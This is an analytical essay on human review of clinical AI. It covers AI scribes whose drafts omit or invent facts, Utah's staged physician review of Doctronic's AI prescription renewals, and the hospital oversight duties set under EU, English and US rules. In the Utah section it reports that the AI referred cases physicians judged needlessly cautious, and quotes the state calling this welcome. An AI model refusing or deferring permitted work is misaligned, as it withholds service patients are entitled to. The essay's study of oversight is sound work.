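A better model would do little to close this gap. A newer model than GPT-4o might give safe advice in 98% of alerts instead of 92%, but officers already received good advice in most cases and followed it only partly or not at all.

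### What a compulsory acknowledgement secures

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen came to a Penda clinic during the first month of the 2025 rollout. The tool produced several red alerts recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not yet appear reliably and the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

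A working acknowledgement would have answered that question. If the software shows the alert, waits for a click and records the time, the clinic knows that the warning reached the screen and that someone dismissed it. The clinic can then tell whether engineers need to fix the display or someone needs to ask the clinician why she dismissed the alert.

But the click does not show that the clinician read the alert, understood it or had a good reason to reject it. She can acknowledge it as quickly as she would close any other window, then continue the visit as if it had never appeared. Neither study compared compulsory acknowledgement with alerts that clinicians could leave unopened, so nobody knows how much the compulsion adds, though it added very little in the first month of the rollout, when the alerts were also slow and unreliable.

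Asking the clinician for a reason would provide more information, though hurried users may type anything that lets them continue. Penda's managers could see which visits ended in red, but they used this mainly to coach clinicians afterward, too late to help those patients. For the most dangerous alerts, the software could also notify a second clinician before the patient leaves. Penda has just over 1,000 visits a day, and if a fifth of them end in red, each clinic would have about a dozen a day to check. That is probably too many for a clinic with few senior staff, but the checks could start with a short list of emergencies, such as low oxygen in an infant.

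## AI-written notes and prescription renewals: when review becomes a signature

A doctor's signature on an AI-written note doesn't prove that she has read it, just as a Penda clinician's click on a red alert doesn't prove that he has read the alert. By signing, she accepts responsibility for every line, but signing can be almost as quick as closing a pop-up. A physician who approves an AI-prepared prescription renewal also takes responsibility for something she may not have read.

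### From recording to signed note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It converts the recorded speech to text and works out who said what. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and arranges it as a note. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and sign the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

Errors can enter at each of these steps. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, explains that a scribe may get every word right but attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. The note may then list a doctor's question as a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. The language model may also reverse a denial, so that a patient who said she had no chest pain is recorded as having it. Because the draft reads as if a doctor wrote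 it, the doctor may check it less closely.

Some errors in AI-written notes are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that when cardiologists tried a scribe in Dutch, it turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. The cardiologists also caught a more dangerous error in the draft for a patient who had described a history of cancer. The draft said "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which a doctor could easily have written.

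The signature matters so much because few other checks come before it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, director of a human factors research center at the hospital group MedStar Health, points out that the United States has no federal system for vetting the safety of many of these tools, which leaves the job to hospitals. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 study of a single medical group, found that clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. A hospital that approves a scribe on those terms assumes that its doctors will read every draft.

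### Errors in the drafts

Omissions seem to be the most common error. A 2025 comparison of six scribes, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found deleted words or omissions with all six. The evaluators still rated the notes from three scribes excellent and those from the other three good.

Omissions and invented content were both infrequent in the single-group study, but the clinicians audited their own notes. Such audits probably undercount omissions, because a doctor who has forgotten that her patient mentioned a fall won't notice that the draft leaves it out.

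*Beyond human ears* cites studies that found rates of invented content as low as around 1–3%, and gives the example of notes that describe examinations nobody performed. The rates are hard to compare because some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

An error rate also depends on whether researchers measure it per note or per fact. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%), with 36 recorded incorrectly and 10 omitted. In one case, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. If each history contains 20 facts and the errors are independent, about a third of histories will have at least one error. This may partly explain why Ratwani's group finds several errors in each patient encounter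 while other researchers report rates of a few percent.

AI-written notes should be compared with doctors' own notes, which also have gaps. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive care notes. *For the record*, another review, reports that AI-written notes score well for organization and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, although they can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment. The cardiologists also spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit and made more eye contact with their patients. A hospital has good reasons to want a scribe, but a doctor who checks every draft against her memory of the visit loses some of the time it saves.

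Doctors vary widely in how much they correct before signing. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using an AI scribe. Of these, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. About half thought the errors were insignificant or minor. The doctors who corrected little may have had better software or simpler cases, or they may have signed drafts that their colleagues would have changed.

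Software can measure how much of a draft physicians edit, but a low percentage can mean either that the draft was accurate or that nobody read it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024, and the vendor supplied the percentage of text they edited. The physicians rated only 356 of the notes (4.7%) for errors, and judged how much harm each error could do if it went uncorrected. To find out how many errors do go uncorrected, researchers would have to compare the signed notes with the recordings.

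### How an omission could reach a patient

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man sees his doctor about knee pain. While they are chatting about his holiday, he mentions that ibuprofen gave him a bleeding ulcer while he was abroad. The AI scribe describes the knee in detail but leaves out the ulcer. With another patient waiting, the doctor reads the draft, finds that it matches what she remembers about the knee, and signs it.

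Four months later, the man has an attack of gout and sees a different doctor, who checks the record for any reason to avoid anti-inflammatory drugs, finds none and prescribes naproxen. Naproxen carries the same risk as ibuprofen, and the man's ulcer bleeds again.

Every sentence in the note was true, so the first doctor would have had to notice that something was missing. The second doctor could have asked the patient, but he had a note signed by a colleague and nothing to show that software had written it. If the scribe had invented the words "no history of ulcers", the first doctor would have had a false sentence to catch. But if she had missed it, the second doctor would have been even less likely to ask.

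An investigator might not trace the bleed to the scribe either. MedStar lets staff mark an incident report as possibly involving AI, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. ECRI's survey would also have missed a case like this unless somebody had linked the bleed to the scribe.

### The case against "clinician in the loop"

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before it takes effect. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that such review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. The approach comes from engineering. In medicine, it requires people who are already short of time and attention to catch the errors of complex systems whose workings they can't see, while also caring for patients.

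In their example, a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. Even if she is confident in her judgment, she has an incentive to accept the flag, because overriding it means she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

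Ratwani describes supporting evidence from simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, and 75% missed an error in the draft. Healthcare Innovation's article doesn't give the number of physicians or the kind of error, so the percentage is only a rough guide. The result does fit the automation-bias experiments, in which wrong advice misled even trained and experienced readers. Ratwani attributes the missed errors to people being generally bad at watching for rare ones.

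Most of this evidence concerns clinicians who check AI output on top of their other work. But review may work better if it covers only selected cases, happens while the decision can still change, and is done by someone with paid time for it. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses meet all three conditions, and their program was associated with fewer deaths. Duke limited the number of alerts its nurse had to handle. In the lung pathology trial, specialists working with AI corrected far more diagnoses than they changed from right to wrong, so human review of AI output can do much more good than harm.

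This evidence is limited because neither hospital program could separate the reviewer's effect from the software's. Screening sepsis alerts also differs from reviewing notes, because the nurse knows that each patient on her list may be ill, while nothing in a fluent note shows the doctor which sentence to doubt. The critics therefore have the better evidence on AI-written notes, although much of it comes from simulations in which a missed error harmed nobody.

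Clinics could, in principle, review notes selectively. Of the British doctors, 38% said their scribe made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said the same of patients with complex histories. A clinic could give doctors extra time to check those notes and require a separate check of medicines and allergies in every note. None of the studies above tested this approach.

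### Utah's staged review of prescription renewals

Utah is trying another way to ration reviewers' time, checking everything at first and then less and less. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic, under a state program that temporarily waives certain rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms.

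A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If it approves the request, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

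The agreement's list covers about 190 drugs, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191, and Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192. Doctronic left out injectable drugs as a precaution.

The review has three phases:

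| | Patients covered | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out |
| Phase two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription goes out |
| Phase three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250 patients are a total for all drugs, and the agreement sets no minimum for any class. With about 190 drugs, that averages little more than one patient per drug, so phase one could end before a physician has reviewed a single renewal of flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The total is also small for detecting rare errors. If physicians find no serious error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The agreement lists the rates that Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the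 AI, but sets no minimum standard for them.

The system must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. It must also refer the case if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. However, if the system can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it gives the patient only an email address for technical support.

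Another clause protects clinicians who work for Doctronic. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a provider for relying on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", if the provider has no direct contact with the patient. The clause doesn't stop patients from suing the company if they are harmed, but it allows a prescription to carry a clinician's name when no clinician has reviewed it.

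### What has happened since

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because, it said, a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two could begin.

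About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and as yet no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic analyzed the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated none of those it reported above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

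In May, the state published results for the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous, because a second opinion could only raise it. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first physician would hesitate over about 65 of those, and about 22 would get neither physician's approval. In phase two, those 22 prescriptions would go out before anyone looked at them, and in phase three a physician might never see them.

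In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah said that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is a sensible standard for judgments on which doctors differ. But the physicians worked for Doctronic and were judging information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a symptom, two physicians might both approve the renewal for the same bad reason. The state has begun an independent review.

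The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. The state's report, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That change would move a threshold, so physicians' earlier approvals would be weaker evidence about the system in use. The agreement's review provisions don't restart the count of 250 after such a change.

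KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, the program was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had gone through the system or the state had held the program back. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. It is not yet clear which version the state will enforce.

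Critics object to the whole design. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, warned the state that staged review makes human checking occasional rather than continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and preserve physicians' oversight. The state has since set up a working group with the board. It has also removed one drug from the list, according to its slides, or two, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

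Utah has also extended the model, announcing three more pilots in October (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. One of the new companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the medical board before approval and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

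Whether staged review is safer than reviewing everything depends on how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 renewals in a month are wrong. If a physician checks a random 5%, there is about a 40% chance that her sample includes any of the ten. If she recognizes only one error in four, as in Ratwani's simulations, her chance of finding any falls to about 12%. If she reviewed all 1,000 at that rate, she would probably find two or three errors and approve the other seven or eight. Sampling over a long period can show whether a system is getting worse, but it can't protect the patients outside the sample.

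### What makes a review point work

A reviewer needs to see the source. For a note, that is the recording or transcript, ideally linked to each sentence, and for a renewal, the pill bottle, the pharmacy data and the patient's record. Without these, she can judge only whether the AI's account is consistent with itself. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides later listed improved record requirements among its changes. None of the scribe studies above measured how many more errors doctors catch when they have the transcript beside the draft. Access to sources helps only if the reviewer reads them properly, as the dermatology experiment with CORA suggests.

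She also needs time. There is some experimental evidence that pathology experts rely more on AI recommendations under time pressure. But neither Utah's agreement nor the published results state how many minutes a physician spends on a renewal. A physician who approves 60 an hour has one minute for each, which allows a less thorough review than the ten minutes available at six an hour. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member asked at the June meeting how to give clinicians an incentive to spend time evaluating AI. Utah could require Doctronic to report review times each month along with the agreement rates.

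A reviewer must be able to refuse without penalty. Even extra effort can act as a penalty, since people in the annotation experiment corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took more work. The effect of discipline or legal liability is less certain. The nurses' union survey and Beebe's case at UC Davis show that some nurses believe they can't refuse, but not how often this leads them to accept a wrong output. In Utah, the first physician withheld agreement in 9% of cases, so Doctronic's reviewers evidently felt able to object. But they work for a company that gains from approvals, which is a reason to prefer reviewers the medical board has chosen.

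Finally, someone should test the reviewer with seeded errors, known mistakes inserted to see whether she catches them. Researchers used this method in Ratwani's simulations and in the trial in Pakistan, but none of the sources on scribes or Utah's pilot describes it in routine use. A hospital could insert a false allergy into a few drafts each month and have the software remove it before the note enters the record, whether or not the doctor catches it.

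The results would also let the hospital estimate how many real errors get through. If doctors catch a quarter of the seeded errors and correct 10 real errors in every 1,000 notes, those notes probably contained about 40 real errors, and about 30 are still in patients' records. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A small test also gives only a rough answer: if doctors catch five of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be from about 9% to 49%. Omissions are the hardest to test, because the hospital would have to delete something the patient said and then make sure it went back in.

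## What rules ask of the hospital as well as the manufacturer

Only a reviewer's employer can give her the original recording, enough time and permission to refuse. Most law on medical technology applies to manufacturers, and a manufacturer can't put a second nurse on a night shift. The European Union, England and the United States also set expectations for hospitals, though these differ in how binding they are. In each place, the practical questions are who must train the users, who sets the threshold and who staffs the review.

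### How the AI Act divides oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses it at work. The company that sells a sepsis model is a provider, and the hospital that runs it is a deployer. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, two articles divide responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer.

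Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not help much, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed wrong advice despite their AI training.

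The first two paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 26* require a hospital, as the deployer, to take measures to follow the system's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German technology association, similarly says that the provider builds in the technical means of oversight and the deployer finds qualified people to carry it out. A European hospital could hardly claim that an overseer has authority if she is unsure, as Melissa Beebe was, whether she may decline to act on an alert.

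The hospital decides how many reviewers to use and how many minutes they spend on each case. Neither article makes anyone responsible for setting the threshold. The hospital has to use the threshold in the provider's instructions if they fix one, and can choose its own within any range they allow. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, also lists duties to monitor the system, inform others of a risk and suspend use.

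Article 4's training requirement covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this in July 2026. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still take into account what their staff already know, where the staff will use the system and on whom.

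One reason the European Union gave for the change was the burden on smaller enterprises. Another argument for the change is that the Act never defined a sufficient level, so a hospital would have struggled to prove that its staff had reached one. But under the new wording, a hospital could plausibly comply by offering a general course, even if a nurse who joined after the launch never learned what a score of 68 meant.

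### Later dates, and who escapes them

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without rewording them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, they will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. This date covers AI in products for which other EU law already requires an independent safety assessment. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses in the Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients. Neither article covers software outside these two groups. That may include an AI scribe that only drafts notes, although the evidence on unread drafts suggests that scribes need effective review just as much.

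Many older systems will also be exempt. If a provider has put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers deployers. If a company launches a deterioration alert in June 2028 and a private hospital buys the unchanged product in 2031, neither would have to comply with Article 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a public hospital's position may depend on whether it counts as a public authority.

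Further changes could narrow the manufacturer's duties. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that overlapping parts of the AI Act need not also apply. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. Hospitals could then still have a duty under the AI Act to staff the oversight of a system, while device law governs the system's oversight features.

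A larger change is pending in a proposal to simplify the EU's device regulations and reduce the burden on manufacturers, which the European Parliament (2025) recorded in December 2025. The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply unless the Commission separately adopts them (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*). Under the amended Act, Article 26 does not apply to products in that part either, so the hospital's duties would disappear along with the manufacturer's unless device law replaced them. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, now regards this revision as the main way to address the concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved.

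### England's two safety cases

England already requires both manufacturers and hospitals to assess the safety of digital health tools. A standard called DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify the ways a tool could harm patients, reduce those risks and keep the assessment up to date. DCB0160 requires the organization that deploys the tool to do the same for its own setting. Each produces a clinical safety case, the evidence that it has made the tool acceptably safe. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, must carry out the work.

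A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own for every product. The hospital's safety case is the right place to deal with the problems on the night nurse's ward. In a good DCB0160 assessment, the hospital would treat an unanswered alert as a hazard, identify who is free to respond at two in the morning, and record what it had done about staff who missed the training.

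Both standards are legal requirements under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England was reviewing them in 2025. The BMJ Group, reporting on a 2026 analysis, still describes them as statutory but says nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025 to find out how many tools had the documents. Of these, 204 replied. The 178 that gave a total number of tools in use had 14,747 deployments between them, counting a product once for each organization that used it. Between 143 and 151 organizations answered the questions about safety cases.

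| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and hospital's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organization answered every question. They imply that about 26% of deployments had the manufacturer's safety case and 22% had the hospital's, so manufacturers and hospitals failed to document safety at roughly the same rate. In the median organization, 25.6% of tools had both. The overall share was lower, at 17.3%, probably because organizations with very many tools tended to do worse.

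These figures cover all digital health tools, so they can't show whether AI tools do better or worse. The widely reported figure of more than 10,000 tools without any assurance is an extrapolation; organizations reported 5,982. They also disagreed about what to count. Some NHS trusts reported as few as three tools and others more than 1,000, and one respondent thought only its "five core" record systems qualified. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust put its total at about 135 systems, 11 of them with both safety cases, and warned that others might define the category differently. By contrast, Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust's *FOI/25/360* reports both safety cases for 32 of 48 systems.

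Someone may have assessed the risks even where the document is missing. One organization told the researchers that suppliers should provide the manufacturer's safety case by default, but that it neither asked for one nor recorded it. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have a commercial interest in hospitals taking the standards seriously. But the numbers came from the organizations themselves, which had an incentive to report as many safety cases as they could find. In Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, calls the findings "alarming" but not surprising.

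People disagree about how dangerous the gap is. In 2024 the same council argued that systems that have run for years without trouble are probably lower-risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that serious faults can go unnoticed for years. For example, a coding error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, affected more than 260,000 people over seven years before anyone found or acted on it. A long record without complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the case doesn't show that a safety case would have caught the error.

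Thirteen organizations reported having both safety cases for every tool, and the largest had 50 tools. Full compliance is therefore possible, at least on paper, for a moderately sized collection.

### American clearance and voluntary guidance

In the United States, FDA clearance applies to a product and its intended use. The agency can require a manufacturer to provide training, as it does for IDx-DR, but it does not decide how many nurses a hospital employs to answer alerts. It responded to possible misuse of stroke-triage software with a letter reminding providers of the intended use.

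Much clinical software never goes through this review. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must be for health professionals, must not analyze medical images or signals, and must let the user independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in guidance issued in January 2026. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of options, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

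The exemption makes sense if clinicians check the basis for a recommendation and can tell when it is unsound. The physicians in the CORA experiment often could not tell. A hospital that buys exempt software can't assume that a regulator has tested its accuracy or how well users check its recommendations.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), describes American oversight as fragmented. Several federal agencies share it, states are adding their own laws, and many administrative and documentation tools fall outside federal regulation.

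Voluntary guidance partly fills the gap, though hospitals can ignore it without breaking the law. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI, train staff, monitor tools after launch and report safety events confidentially. Joyce and colleagues note that its definition of a safety event includes unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses. A correct alert that a nurse closes could therefore count as a safety event even if a colleague notices the problem in time.

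| | EU AI Act | NHS standards in England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains users | Provider and hospital support AI literacy; hospital ensures that overseers have training | Hospital, as its risk assessment requires | Hospital, under voluntary guidance; manufacturer where the FDA requires it |
| Who sets the threshold | Provider, or hospital within the instructions | Manufacturer assesses the design; hospital assesses its own setting | Manufacturer, or hospital where the product allows |
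| Who staffs the review | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Main weakness | Oversight duties for devices start in August 2028 | Little monitoring or enforcement | Hospital guidance is voluntary |

### Duke's operating model

The Duke white paper is useful because it turns general duties into specific jobs. It draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, and describes how Duke Health, the home of Sepsis Watch, handles AI safety. Its advice would apply to the deterioration tool on the night nurse's ward roughly as follows.

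Before launch, the hospital names two owners for the tool. A clinical owner understands the ward's work, and a technical owner understands the software, even if an outside company supplied it. They write a plan covering known risks, training, monitoring and what to do if the tool has to stop. A separate governance team, preferably one that includes neither owner, reviews the plan. The hospital also enters the tool in a searchable inventory that records its purpose, its intended users and the people accountable for it. When an owner changes jobs, someone else has to take over the role.

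The nurse learns the tool's known risks, and how to report a problem, before she uses it. For high-risk tools, Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also require a formal credential. That would have kept a nurse who missed the launch training from answering alerts alone, but the ward would have needed someone else to answer them at night.

After launch, the hospital tracks how people use the tool, retrains them as needed and removes access for serious misuse. Removing access makes sense for a doctor who repeatedly uses triage software to make diagnoses. It is harder with alerts, because a nurse who loses them still has patients who may deteriorate, so the hospital must send the alerts to somebody else. Managers also have to distinguish misuse from justified overrides, because treating a high override rate as misconduct gives nurses a reason to follow false alarms.

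Suppose the man's delayed treatment leads to an incident report. Duke's reporting form has an AI flag, which brings an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team into the usual investigation, alongside the tool's two owners. They could find that the alert was correct but followed four false alarms, and that the nurse had missed the training. They would record the cause, severity and remedy, and the owners would carry out the remedy.

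The flag, like MedStar's, still depends on somebody suspecting that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that staff don't always know that AI is part of their workflow and that patients rarely see it. They suggest catching lesser problems with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside the output. Duke keeps a separate record of concerns that aren't safety events, such as a tool that fits badly into the ward's routine. Its dashboards also show normalized counts, which presumably adjust for how much staff use each tool. If so, Duke has a version of the denominator that national databases lack.

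A pause plan sets out which safety measures the hospital will watch, how bad they must get before it acts, and who then decides. Without one, the people who championed the tool may end up debating in the middle of an incident whether the evidence is strong enough. The plan also needs a substitute workflow. If the hospital turns off a deterioration alert on Friday and tells only the IT department, nurses may take the lack of alerts over the weekend to mean that their patients are stable. At a minimum, every shift has to know that the alerts have stopped, and somebody has to take over the checks they used to prompt.

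The white paper lists human review as a safeguard but warns that it is "not foolproof" because of automation bias. It recommends measures to keep clinicians engaged and suitably skeptical but doesn't specify which ones work. It also says that many health systems lack the staff and expertise for all these safeguards. A small hospital could probably name two owners and write a pause plan, but it might not have a specialist to review every flagged event.

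### Whether the duties reduce harm

None of these rules or models comes with evidence that it has reduced harm to patients. The AI Act's oversight duties have not begun to apply to high-risk systems. The NHS study counted safety cases but did not compare injuries at organizations with and without them. The Duke white paper describes a process but gives no results from before and after it was introduced.

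Wider experience with patient safety suggests caution. The National Academy of Medicine points to successes, such as fewer hospital-acquired infections, but concludes that the overall rate of patient harm has proved hard to reduce despite decades of effort.

The best support for these duties comes from programs that did what the rules describe, though they didn't test the rules themselves. Kaiser Permanente paid remote nurses to review alerts, and its program was associated with fewer deaths. At Penda, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching began. These results make it plausible that assigning staff to review alerts and training people at work can help, but they don't show that a law requiring "necessary competence" leads a hospital to do either.

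In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, appointing an overseer does not by itself make a hospital's oversight effective. They think researchers do not yet understand the conditions under which oversight works, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

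One objection is that paperwork can stand in for safety. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. In England, Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that organizations copied from one another or barely adapted from a template, and others that nobody updated after the system changed. A hospital with a full set of such documents would still get a perfect score in a freedom-of-information study. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, about half the length of the AI course in Pakistan. They may then have to tell senior managers to delay a purchase.

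Paperwork also tends to focus on approval. At Bryan Health, a system the Duke white paper presents as an example, five groups each use a 12-question assessment, so a full review involves 60 questions before launch. Bryan Health is still working out its criteria for monitoring a tool after launch. Checking risks beforehand is worthwhile, but it happens too early to detect failures in use.

Still, the documents are useful, even if filing them doesn't immediately make anyone safer. If a safety case assumes that a nurse will answer each alert within ten minutes, an investigator can compare that assumption with what happened. A worried nurse can call the named owner. Oskrochi and colleagues are probably right that missing safety cases are a sign of poor practice, although a completed one isn't a reliable sign of good practice.

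A regulator or hospital board could easily check whether a safety case matches what happens on the ward. It could pick ten alerts from the previous night and trace who saw each one, what training that person had, what they decided and whether they had the authority to decide it. To find out whether the duties prevent harm, a health system could introduce them at its hospitals in random order and compare patients' outcomes during the rollout. It would have to measure those outcomes from medical records rather than incident reports, because a hospital with a new AI flag and better-trained staff will probably report more incidents even as it becomes safer.
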